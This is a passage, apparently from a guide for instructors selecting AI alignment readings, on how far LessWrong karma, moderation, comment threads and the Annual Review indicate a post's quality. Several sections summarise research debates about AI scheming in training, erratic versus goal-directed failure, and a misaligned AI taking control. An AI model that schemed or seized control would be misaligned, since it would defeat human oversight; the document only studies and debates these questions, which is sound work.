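Vote weighting could make karma depend more on agreement. Users earn heavier votes by writing things that others upvote, so people who share the site's outlook will tend to gain influence, which they can use to upvote others like themselves. The effect may be modest, because vote strength rises slowly. When the team compared the votes of users above 1,000 karma with those of all voters in the second Annual Review, it found no major differences among the leading posts. In the third, voters as a whole put microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID, in first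 place. A commenter thought it natural that high-karma users would be keener on technical alignment posts. Experienced users may know more about alignment, or just like it more. Either way, their votes favour posts written for experienced readers rather than beginners.

### The dispute over Alignment Forum membership

Alignment Forum karma comes from a much smaller group, so how people get in matters more. One researcher complained publicly that they had applied three times without an answer and could reach the moderators only through a personal contact. A software fault had also prevented them from replying to comments on a post they had co-written. They thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Forum, and warned that a membership based so heavily on trust could look like "an old boys' club".

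A moderator apologised and promised to fix the fault, but defended the policy. The moderator argued that members are more like curators than authors because they can promote other people's work, and that the team has to trust their judgement. When the team was planning the site, almost every researcher it consulted refused to take part in an open forum because most such forums were of such low quality. Outsiders could still comment on LessWrong, and the team usually promoted good comments on Alignment Forum posts within a day.

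The moderator added that most academic discussion is private, so the Forum was unusually public. The researcher replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and take part if it is accepted, whereas a would-be Forum member can only post on LessWrong and hope that someone notices. The distinction is fair because conferences give every author an answer, even if their decisions are often arbitrary.

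Neither side disputed that the team chooses members partly on trust. This probably keeps out many careless voters, but also some competent people whom nobody on the team knows. The researcher also pointed out that much of the wider AI community then regarded long-term AI safety as a fringe concern. People who held that view were unlikely to build the long record of alignment work that membership requires. A high omega score is therefore good evidence that established alignment researchers found a post worthwhile, but not that its argument would persuade a sceptical machine-learning researcher or computer science students, who may well start out as sceptics.

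### Effort, style and AI-written text

The author who joked about how to get karma had noticed that their quick posts tended to do better than the ones they worked hardest on. They spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that took a few hours each then got 57, 60 and 121. They thought this was because a month of work fills a post with "boring technical details", while a quick post is full of stories and speculation and is more fun to read. They also thought that the kind of rigour referees like, such as a comprehensive literature review, lowers a post's karma on LessWrong.

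Five posts by one person are weak evidence, and the author was replying to someone who believed the opposite, that LessWrong rewards visible effort and that highly rated posts are nearly always long. But the point about literature reviews matters for teaching, because a survey of who has argued what, and where they disagree, may be what a newcomer needs even if regular readers find nothing new in it. An instructor looking for one should search by topic and pay little attention to its score.

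*Improving on the Karma System* suggests why careful work might earn less karma. Someone who skims can vote on 20 posts in the time a careful reader takes to finish one, so skimmers cast most of the votes. Posts with immediate appeal get quick upvotes, and readers pass over difficult ones without voting. Nobody has measured how much this happens on LessWrong, but it would explain why the recommendation engine's developers found votes so unhelpful.

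AI-written text makes it even harder to judge a post by its style. Polished prose used to be weak evidence that the author had made an effort, but a chatbot can now produce it in seconds. One user who wanted stricter rules had already seen obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 karma.

LessWrong tightened its policy on LLM-written text in 2026. Authors must now put text that an LLM has written or substantially edited into a labelled block that names the model. They may still use an LLM for research or light editing without a label. Software scans each post and rejects it if too much unlabelled text looks machine-written. This check now applies to established users as well as new ones. First-time writers may not submit any AI text, according to a note that LessWrong added to its earlier policy.

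The moderators' main reason is that a post should be testimony. When an author writes that they are confident of something, readers should be able to ask why and get an answer from a person who believes it. Instructors have the same interest, because a seminar can't usefully discuss why an author holds a view if no one holds it.

It is hard to decide which posts count as AI-written. Neel Nanda, who has two posts on Berkeley's reading list, said he often dictates a rough draft, has an LLM turn it into prose and then edits the result. He worried that he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that the four he named looked fine and that the detector hadn't flagged any of them. When he suggested letting authors vouch for their own text, a moderator answered that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging this.

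Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that the forum scans all new posts and labels each one with the level of AI writing it contains. This gives readers more information than LessWrong's system, which doesn't label posts that pass its scan. Both systems depend on detectors that can be wrong, and neither checks whether the content is true. Posts from before these policies may contain unlabeled AI text.

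### What a score or a star permits an instructor to infer

A high karma score means that regular readers wanted more posts like this one, or that a few influential users wanted it strongly. It also usually means that many people in the field have seen the post, which can make it worth assigning even if it is wrong, because students will meet its ideas elsewhere. It is only moderate evidence of lasting value. If the correlation of 0.355 is about right, a post in the top tenth of nominated posts by karma has roughly a three in four chance of finishing in the top half of the Review vote. An instructor can reasonably use karma to shortlist posts on one topic from about the same period, but should read them before choosing which to assign.

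By the same calculation, a post in the bottom tenth still has about a one in four chance of finishing in the top half, so a low score isn't enough reason to reject a post that a knowledgeable person has recommended. The number of votes helps to interpret a low score. Twelve points from six votes probably means that few people finished reading the post, which often happens with long, technical posts. If the twelve points came from 60 votes, readers disagreed sharply, and the post might be a good choice for a seminar. A score well below zero is a real warning, though the comments should show whether readers objected to the argument, the tone or the author.

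A curation star shows that at least one moderator thought the post deserved a wide audience. None of the correlations above shows whether curated posts hold up better than others, so the star's value depends on how much the instructor trusts the moderators' taste. Moderators sometimes post a notice explaining why they curated a post and what reservations they had, which is more useful than the star. The lack of a star means almost nothing because moderators curate so few posts.

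## Whether comment threads find errors

Unlike a vote, a comment can point to the step that is wrong. If commenters did this reliably, an instructor could trust a much-discussed post about as much as a refereed paper. Rohin Shah expected forum reviewers to miss the details, and three disputes from 2024 to 2026 provide a partial test of that prediction. All three were about prominent work, so they are better evidence of what public criticism can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

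### A physicist checks the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it on its own website in April 2025, with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts, though some saw only parts. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks.

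*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reported serious faults in the forecast on 19 June 2025, about eleven weeks after the forecast was published. Its pseudonymous author, a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI, had read the simulation code, which is only about 300 lines long.

His main target was a growth curve. The forecasters measured AI by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete 80 percent of the time. They gave about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, the time needed for *n* doublings is

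*T* + *T*(1 − *a*) + *T*(1 − *a*)² + … = *T*(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a*

This sum never exceeds *T*/*a*, however large *n* gets. The forecasters used *T* = 4.5 months and *a* = 10 percent, so the limit is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever time horizon it starts from.

A Reddit user had already found that the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder when the starting time horizon was changed from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. titotal credited the Reddit user with prompting him to look more closely. He accepted that a curve like the model's could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it. Another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted the historical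 data equally well and predicted a time horizon of only a few months in 2030.

He also found places where the write-up didn't match the code. The forecasters' preferred method seemed to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, but the simulation used estimates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of that fit. A graph that members of the team had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, compared the graph with actual runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

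Shah expected reviewers to miss details like these, and hundreds of earlier readers had not got them fixed. Even someone who had worked with the code missed many of them. In *The practical value of flawed models*, this person recalls that they distrusted the growth curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but did not notice how strange it was and missed several of the other problems. An outsider with the right training did better, which fits Joe Collman's argument that a reviewer only needs to make different mistakes from the author.

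The authors responded well. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was posted. Replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, he acknowledged "a few mistakes and communication issues", promised to fix most of them and awarded titotal $500. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first he denied that the critique would change the team's median forecast much, but later edited his reply to say it plausibly might. The authors published a longer response in December 2025, six months after the critique. They have defended publishing even a flawed model, partly because people like titotal can then see the reasoning and criticise it.

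titotal made mistakes too. He had accused the write-up of a falsehood for leaving out the estimates that replaced the RE-Bench fit, then found them in a table he had overlooked and apologised, though he still thought the presentation misleading. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of his critique but argues that he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. And faults in a model don't show that its forecast is wrong, since a bad calculation can still give the right date.

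A student who reads only the scenario will probably not learn about this dispute, because it concerns a technical appendix and took place on other sites. When titotal wrote, the *AI 2027* website still had a version of the graph with a wrong data point, though the team had corrected it in later copies.

### Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper

Public criticism came faster in February 2026. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had asked how very capable AI will fail. It might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might behave erratically, like a person whose life is a mess. The researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a part that stayed the same across attempts (bias) and a part that changed (variance):

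error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence in this sense is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20. Its error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 50 percent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has an error of 0.05 and an incoherence of 80 percent.

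The main critique came from RobertM (2026), the LessWrong team member who had defended the Annual Review. His post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, appeared on 4 February, within days of the blog post that accompanied the paper. He argued that readers would take "incoherent" in its everyday sense and conclude that powerful AI was unlikely to pursue a goal of its own, even though a highly competent superintelligence could score as very incoherent if its few errors were random. He also thought the abstract emphasised the wrong results. It mentions that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but by his reading, incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments.

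The paper's team replied twice. In the first reply, the writer accepted some of the criticism, regretted the word "coherence", suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. In the second, the team announced a revised blog post and apologised for the original, which it had put together much more hastily than the paper.

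The writer of the second reply also defended the paper, pointing out that two of the three settings in its summary figure show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. One of these two is a survey of people's opinions, which RobertM thought did not belong with the experiments. They disagreed more deeply about what counts as evidence. The paper's defender expects trends measured on today's models to predict the failures of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do. RobertM doesn't think those trends are relevant to the question.

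They also disagreed about the paper's mathematical remark that systems which act as optimisers of a fixed goal are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning roughly that a system picked at random would almost never be one. RobertM quoted a rebuttal by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which argued that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare in this sense, yet developers build them, because training doesn't pick systems at random. The paper's defender agreed and said this was the point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to instil. Both sides accepted the mathematics but still disagreed about whether it gives any reason to expect erratic AI.

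RobertM also had to correct his post. He had originally written that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment", and a commenter, David Johnston, objected that several of the results were unclear. RobertM admitted he had been sloppy, changed the wording and added a note at the top of the post attributing the edits to Johnston's comment. Referees' reports rarely get this kind of checking, because few people see them.

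Other people in the thread under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* put in much less work. One critic admitted to having read the blog post but not the paper, and another participant admitted to not even skimming the paper. A third asked whether the headline result was trivial, since models naturally make more random mistakes on harder tasks. The paper partly answers this objection. The researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found more incoherence in the longer ones even though accuracy was about the same. An instructor who relied on the thread could easily think the objection is stronger than it is.

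This case also allows a rare comparison with peer review. ICLR 2026 accepted *The Hot Mess of AI* with the disputed sentence in its abstract. The referees may have raised the same objection as RobertM, but neither they nor he got the sentence removed. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues often use "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the abstract now describes failures, rather than models, as incoherent. The sentence about larger models and the remark about measure zero remain.

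The blog post changed more. Hägele and colleagues now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and they have added a paragraph on the limits of their method. The page has no note about the revision and no link to RobertM's critique, so a student who reads it today benefits from the criticism without learning that there was any. An instructor who assigns the critique alongside the blog post should warn students that some of the passages RobertM quotes are no longer in the post.

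More objections appeared later in separate posts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" lumps together problems with different causes and remedies. Neither objection is in the original thread, so someone who read all of it would still miss them.

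### A post that challenged the site's own view

In the third case, the post itself was the dissent. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published on LessWrong in February 2024, attacks an argument for expecting AI to scheme. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because very many possible goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and seek power later, and comparatively few would not.

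Belrose and Pope answered that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should be useless outside their training data, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than work on it. In practice, networks often work well on new data.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments that they had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count the programs a network might implement, and that many more programs correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one. With this count, the argument doesn't predict that networks will fail on new data. Belrose did not concede, because she thought the idealised mathematics behind Hubinger's reply, which involves infinitely long programs, was irrelevant to deep learning.

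Commenters in this thread quickly found the weakest point in the post. They didn't settle whether it was fatal, because that depends on which mathematical model best describes training, and few readers can judge that. A student who reads only the post is likely to miss the exchange, which would make a better seminar topic than the post alone.

Many LessWrong commenters believed the argument this post attacked, so they had a strong motive to find a flaw in it. They have less reason to look for flaws in a post that supports their view. Some still dismissed the post two years later with little argument. One participant in the "Hot Mess" thread complained that both works used data on something superficially related to make a big conceptual point. That may be a fair criticism of either, but an instructor can't do much with it without an example.

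### Three volunteers who wrote full reviews

In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret made the best attempt to find out whether forum posts could get something like a referee's report. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they set out to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like by doing it. They planned to review posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported the project, but it was never official.

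adamShimi had in mind a review that the author of a fairly polished post could request. The author would get outside criticism, and the post would get a tag showing that somebody had reviewed it. The three would consider any research on the Alignment Forum, including posts about timelines and specific risks, and excluded only things like podcast transcripts. They knew that their own choices would lean towards what they were comfortable with, so they asked readers for suggestions.

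It wasn't obvious what a review of a conceptual post should examine. adamShimi wondered whether the reviewable part of a research agenda was really the research behind it. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas, and thought early review would be useful wherever an agenda relied on specific assumptions and arguments. An instructor can likewise check whether a post relies on specific assumptions and arguments. A post that mostly announces a plan gives critics little to refute, so a friendly thread beneath it is weak evidence that the plan is good.

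The first review was of Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which is about what developers could build with a trillion times as much computing power. Kokotajlo had suggested two of his own posts. The other post had crisper logic and was easier to check, but he wanted feedback on this one because it mattered more to people's decisions. The review got 65 karma and 21 comments, so there was some demand for such reviews. A second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski, came out that summer.

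The series stopped after two reviews and did not lead to an official process, so Habryka was still looking for a stopgap in January 2023. The most likely reason it stopped is lack of time, since its three reviewers, unlike the Alignment Journal's, were unpaid. Two reviews are too few to show whether the method catches errors, but the series' short run suggests that volunteers are unlikely to sustain such reviews across a whole forum.

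### Why silence is hard to interpret

Critics mostly examine posts that already have many readers. titotal was happy to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind because it kept spreading. Kokotajlo advised the three reviewers to sort all Alignment Forum posts by karma and start at the top, reasoning that flaws matter most in the posts people like best. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but a post with 30 karma may have no objections simply because no critic examined it.

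Authors often can't tell what a lack of comments means either. Gordon Seidoh Worley told adamShimi that hardly anyone had engaged with his post on a method for choosing between approaches to AI safety, and that he didn't know whether readers disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to discuss. He had published the underlying work as a paper, so in this case a reader could learn more from the paper's publication than from the thread.

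Readers can also misunderstand a post without this showing in the comments. Another researcher co-wrote a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to AI alignment, and several people later approached him to ask why he thought quantum computing was useful. He could tell that something was wrong with the explanation and wanted a reviewer to identify it. Students would probably misread the same passages, and an instructor who saw no confused comments would have no warning.

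Sometimes a reader objects to an argument, but nobody judges whether the objection is right. Kokotajlo believed he had refuted an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, and he asked for a third opinion because the argument still seemed to be widely accepted. A newcomer who found only the original argument or only Kokotajlo's reply might think the question was settled.

The order of comments causes further trouble. A reader of LessWrong's FAQ pointed out that when the site puts the highest-scoring comments first, early comments keep collecting votes because more people see them. Somebody who finds a serious error three weeks later has little incentive to write it up, since few people will scroll down that far. The reader proposed ranking comments by upvotes per view, with an adjustment so that a comment with very few views doesn't jump to the top:

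score = (upvotes + *a*) / (views + *b*)

Here *a*/*b* is the average rate of upvotes per view. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, that rate is 2 percent. An early comment with 40 upvotes from 2,000 views then scores 41/2,050, or 2 percent. A late one with 8 upvotes from 100 views scores 9/150, or 6 percent, so it would come first. One person replied that they thought the team had already changed the default order. An instructor can avoid the problem by sorting the comments by date and reading the most recent ones, which takes a minute.

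Some potential critics may never join the thread. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who studies how AI can learn what people want, complains that the community seems designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His example is an economist who published an early alignment paper that could be read as suggesting the problem is easier than Yudkowsky thinks, then posted about it on LessWrong. This is a single secondhand account, but if economists stay away, a LessWrong thread is a poor test of any post that relies on economics, however many comments it has.

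### Authors who can remove their critics

Many LessWrong authors can exclude critics from the comments on their posts, whereas a journal author can't dismiss the referees, who report to an editor. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a user with more than 50 karma can moderate comments on their own personal blog posts, and one with more than 2,000 can also do so on their own Frontpage posts. They can delete a comment with or without a public notice, delete a whole thread "without a trace", and ban a user from one of their posts or from all of them.

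The author must first choose a moderation style. Under "Easy Going", the mildest, the author deletes only obvious spam and trolling. Under "Norm Enforcing", the author sets particular rules, which appear above the comments. Under "Reign of Terror", the author can delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive. The site's staff encourage authors to stick to the style they have announced. Anyone whose comment is deleted gets a private copy, and deletions and bans appear in a public moderation log, although few newcomers would think to look for it.

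Supporters of these powers argue that people write more when they have some control over the discussion. Without it, an author who dreads a particular commenter may post on a private blog, where readers can't object at all. Opponents answer that authors are the last people who should decide which objections readers see. A banned critic can publish a separate post, but someone who reaches the original from a syllabus may not find it.

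Moderators can also ban commenters, and in August 2025 Habryka announced a three-year ban for Said Achmiz, one of the site's best-known critics. Achmiz had commented for many years and was known for blunt replies and for asking authors to give examples. Habryka argued that Achmiz's comments put a heavy burden on authors while showing little effort to understand them. Several valued writers had complained, and years of disputes had taken up a great deal of the moderators' time. Achmiz and his defenders thought an author with a sound idea should be able to answer a simple question about it. In their view, readers learn something important when an author can't, and a site that protects authors from such questions will end up with worse ideas.

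The moderators' reasoning goes back to an early essay by Yudkowsky about how online communities decline. A persistent bad commenter can take over a discussion if others feel obliged to keep correcting him, and the best contributors leave first because they have somewhere better to go. One moderator has added that people can mostly tell which arguments are productive but get drawn into unproductive ones anyway. But people who share an outlook may find a challenge to it unproductive just because they have heard it before, while a student who hasn't heard it may need somebody to raise it bluntly.

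Critics know they can be banned, which matters more to an instructor than the loss of one commenter who was never going to check everything. The ban doesn't make earlier threads less useful. The site also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, and users have argued about whether those people were downvoted for poor comments or for unpopular ones. Readers can't tell from a thread how many people decided not to write.

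### How to read a thread

A comment is most useful to an instructor when its objection is specific enough to check. Anyone can confirm with a calculator that titotal's sum never exceeds 45 months, or look up how the "Hot Mess" paper defines incoherence. A comment that calls the premise ridiculous may have 50 karma and still give an instructor nothing to check. Whether the critic quotes the work also matters, since some commenters will not have read it.

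The next thing to check is the author's reply. A concession is the best evidence in a thread that an error is real, because the author had good reason to resist making it. The instructor should then check whether the post has been corrected and, if it hasn't, tell students about the error. A reply that narrows the claim is nearly as useful, since it shows which version the author is willing to defend. If the author never replied to a serious objection, it may have been unanswerable, or the author may have been busy or stopped reading the comments.

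Agreement votes are most informative when they differ from karma. If readers upvoted an objection but disagreed with it, the replies should contain their reasons. If those replies are weak, the objection may deserve more agreement than it got, particularly if it challenges something most LessWrong users believe. When an objection to a popular post gets high agreement, an instructor should take it very seriously, because voters have sided against something many of them liked.

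The best criticism of *AI 2027* and of the "Hot Mess" paper appeared in separate posts, so an instructor should look beyond the comments. An Alignment Forum post can have a "Mentioned in" list at the bottom, which links to later posts that cite it. For instance, the list under adamShimi's request for suggestions links to the review of Kokotajlo's post. For work published elsewhere, searching LessWrong and the EA Forum for its title should turn up most of the responses. If the instructor finds no specific objection either way from someone who has evidently read the whole piece, they should assume that nobody has checked it.

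## What the Annual Review adds after a year

Comment threads mostly record what readers thought in a post's first few weeks. In the Annual Review, some of those readers return when the post is one to two years old to vote on how well it has "stood the test of time", as LessWrong puts it. The process produces a ranking and written reviews. For an instructor, the reviews are usually more useful, partly because of how the vote works.

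### From 4,826 posts to 50

The Review has had the same three stages for several years. In the first, which lasts two weeks, users vote for the posts from a given year that they consider important. A post needs two positive votes to go further. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the Review of posts from 2024, encourages people to vote roughly, from memory, and adjust their votes later.

Users then spend four weeks writing reviews, which are special comments that assess a post. Posts with at least one review go into the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. Voters have to skim the reviews before finalising their votes. The moderators then choose the best posts of the year, relying heavily on the results but reserving some right to depart from them.

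LessWrong announced the results for 2024 on 7 February 2026. The table compares them with the previous year's figures, from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025).

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 (11%) | 671 (14%) |
| In the final | 209 (3%) | 196 (4%) |
| Featured among the year's best | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1%) |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

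Of the 671 nominated posts from 2024, 475 did not reach the final. A post can drop out at this stage because nobody wrote about it, so an instructor shouldn't assume that readers rejected all 475.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming is on Harvard's reading list, came first and wrote six of the 50 featured posts. There were 363 voters, up from 59 in the first Review. That is still a small group to judge a year's writing, and many voted on only a few posts.

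The Review of posts from 2025 had apparently not opened by 5 December 2026. Judging by the dates on LessWrong, the team has launched the Review between 1 and 5 December every year since 2020, so this one will probably start soon, with results likely in February 2027. Until then, the newest posts with a result are from December 2024. The result came 25 months later for a post from January 2024 and 13 months later for one from late December 2024.

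### How the final vote works

Voters choose how strongly to support or oppose each post, and stronger votes cost disproportionately more. This is called quadratic voting. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a 4 costs 10 points and a 9 costs 45. These prices fit the formula

cost = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

where *n* is the strength of the vote. Raising a vote from 3 to 4 therefore costs 4 more points, and raising it from 8 to 9 costs 9 more. Each voter has 500 points. If someone spends more than that, the site scales all their votes down in proportion.

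| Strength of each vote | Cost | Posts a voter can afford to support | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | 45 | 11 | 99 |

The idea is to make people save their strongest votes for the posts they care about most. A voter who gives only 9s can give 11 of them, which add up to about a fifth of the total strength of a voter who spreads the same points across many weak votes.

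In practice, the 500-point budget restrained only some of the voters. Of the 363 voters, 228 cast five votes or fewer, which would use at most 225 points even if every vote were a 9. They could support every post they had an opinion on as strongly as they liked. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* thought 500 points was far too many because only very active users would manage to spend them, and expected to raise some 1s to 4s and some 4s to 9s just to use up the budget. A 9 may therefore mean "crucial", as in the voting instructions, or it may mean that the voter had points to spare.

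The site then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, the same number that sets how much their strong upvotes count towards karma. Suppose a user with 25,000 karma gives a post a 1, a user with 1,000 karma gives it a 4, and a user with 100 karma gives it a −4. Their strong-vote powers are 10, 6 and 3, so the post's total is

(10 × 1) + (6 × 4) + (3 × −4) = 22

Without the weighting, the total would be 1. A 9 from the user with 100 karma would add 27 points, but a 4 from the user with 25,000 would add 40.

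The published results show each vote's strength before this multiplication, which makes it harder to identify the voter. An instructor can't recalculate the ranking from these numbers, but can see whether a post got a lot of mild support or a few 9s alongside some negative votes. The second kind is likely to start a better argument in class.

### What people write when they return to a post

Written reviews range from careful examinations to formalities. One reviewer spent about eight hours on a 2022 post and the paper behind it, which describes a way to find out what a language model internally represents as true. The reviewer spent about half of that time rereading the paper and earlier work, and warned that the topic was outside their expertise and that they might have misunderstood something. Another reviewer described their review of a different 2022 post as "basically a trivial review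 to allow the post to be voted on". Either review was enough to get its post into the final, so an instructor who sees that a post has been through the Review still has to read what the reviewers wrote.

Knowing who wrote a review can help an instructor judge it. Vanessa Kosoy, a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, was the leading reviewer of the posts from 2024. RobertM valued her reviews because she has a coherent outlook of her own and often covers posts that other reviewers don't. He also singled out Zack Davis, the reviewer voters disagreed with most. RobertM disagreed with Davis less than the voters did, and at least one of Davis's reviews influenced RobertM's own vote, so an unpopular review can still be worth reading.

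The reviews of the 2022 post *Simulators* show what a ranking leaves out. The post argues, roughly, that a language model such as GPT is better understood as simulating characters than as an agent with its own goal. RobertM (2023) lists it third in the preliminary vote in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. One reviewer thought that its core thesis was wrong and that many people had confidently drawn false conclusions from it. The reviewer referred readers to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which argues that predicting a text is a different task from imitating its writer.

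Another reviewer complained that the post explained very little, because its theory accounts for any answer GPT-4 gives by saying that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would give that answer. A third found the post obvious at first but came to think that having a name for the idea made a big difference. The post's author agreed that the post mostly makes obvious points and thought that most people who found it controversial had misunderstood it.

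These readers disagreed about whether the post was false, empty or obvious, so they also disagreed about what it claims. Its third place in the vote doesn't show which of them was right. An instructor who assigned the post could give students all four opinions and ask which one fits the text.

Some reviewers find the kind of fault a referee would look for. One examined a post about whether a misaligned AI that had taken control would leave anything for humans. As the reviewer understood it, the post was meant to refute the claim that such an AI might well spend a tiny share of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want. Halfway through, the argument switched to half the universe. The reviewer thought that several of the post's points were correct but that it failed to refute the original claim. Students can check an objection like this by marking each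 amount the post mentions.

Another reviewer objected to an influential post about whether genes could shape what people value. The reviewer argued that evolution had built a lot of control circuitry in the brain before the cortex appeared and could connect the newer areas to it, which would let genes influence complex beliefs and motives indirectly. The reviewer also thought the post had confused many people. An instructor who doesn't know enough neuroscience to judge who is right would at least know what to ask a colleague who does.

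### Authors and critics who changed their minds

Some of the most useful reviews are by the posts' own authors. The instructions invite them to write about what they have learned since publishing. One author had argued that AI might take longer to arrive because computer hardware was improving more slowly than predicted by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A year later, the author thought this argument was mostly wrong because it relied on how fast chips calculate with 32-bit numbers, whereas AI developers now use less precise numbers and circuits designed for them. With those included, hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. The author still stood by most of the post, so an instructor could assign it without that argument, or ask students to find the weak point.

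Another author reviewed their own 2024 post about why evolution didn't make people care only about spreading their genes. They called the post "badly written", said it had deserved the criticism it got, and explained what they had meant. In a case like this, the review may be better to read than the post.

Self-reviews can also correct readers who overestimate how much work went into a post. An earlier BlueDot course assigned a long list of theories of impact for interpretability, which its author wrote in one to three hours. He was very satisfied with it, but said that some of the theories were much more important than others and that he could have written a more robust post. Without the self-review, students who find the list on a syllabus might take it for a considered ranking.

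Authors have a reason to judge their own work kindly, and many report that they still agree with it. Their admissions of error are therefore stronger evidence than their endorsements. The same is true in comment threads.

The Review can also show whether criticisms of a post have held up. When one post from 2022 appeared, a commenter doubted that frightening demonstrations of AI would lead governments to act together. The commenter noted that frightening demonstrations had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In the Review, the same commenter conceded that the events of the past year had counted against this objection. An instructor who had read only the original thread might have given the objection too much weight.

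Events can also make a post look worse. One reviewer of a 2024 post didn't dispute its facts, but thought that Richard Ngo and many LessWrong users had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. Referees in 2024 could have worried about this, but they couldn't have known how it would turn out.

### Reviews as advice to a teacher

*Are we full of bullshit?* asks reviewers for information that voters don't already have. For example, a reviewer could say that they sent the post to about seven people and it helped them understand a particular idea, or that it seems to cause a particular misunderstanding. This is more useful than calling the post great or overrated, and a teacher choosing readings would ask for the same information.

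In the reviews of posts from 2019, one reader described giving up several times on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Princeton and Berkeley assign, until two shorter posts helped them understand its main ideas. Another reviewer recommended their own short post on the subject as an overview, since it leaves out some of the detail in the full series. An instructor assigning the paper could put a shorter post first.

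Another reviewer had linked at least ten times to one post's section on doing research to produce evidence that a problem is difficult, and found that section much more novel and valuable than the rest. Karma, stars and rankings apply to a whole post, so an instructor can learn only from a comment or a review that ten paragraphs of it would be enough.

Reviewers also compare introductions. One thought that a post introducing machine-learning researchers to the risks of advanced AI, and its accompanying paper, were worse than *AGI Safety from First Principles*, an earlier series by Ngo. The reviewer still considered the post one of the best introductions available, and expected the field to need many, each written for a particular community. For a class of computer science students, the version for machine-learning researchers may be the better choice even if the earlier series is better written.

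### Whether hindsight corrects popularity

The Review changes some opinions. One reader who had paid little attention to a post in 2024 found many parts of it insightful on rereading. The top of the ranking can also shift during the process. In an interim ranking of posts from 2024, as of 1 January 2026, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was first and one by Carlsmith was second, but Carlsmith's post finished first. Voters may have changed their minds after reading reviews, or different people may have voted in the final vote.

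But the Review isn't independent of the popularity it is supposed to correct, which is one reason its correlation with karma is hard to interpret. One reviewer of a post from 2024 wrote that they wouldn't normally have voted for it, because its advice seemed extremely obvious to them, but that they did so partly because it had 241 upvotes. This is reasonable if the upvotes are evidence that other people learned something. It also means the post's karma contributed to its Review result, so an instructor who counted both in its favour would count some of the same enthusiasm twice.

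Negative reviews may help a popular post. A new review puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it are more likely to see it and vote for it. A critic who writes a post's first review also helps it reach the final. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* said that a critic could "lie in ambush" until someone else wrote a favourable review, but found this annoying to organise. The commenter suggested letting people mark a review as critical, so that it wouldn't count towards the post reaching the final.

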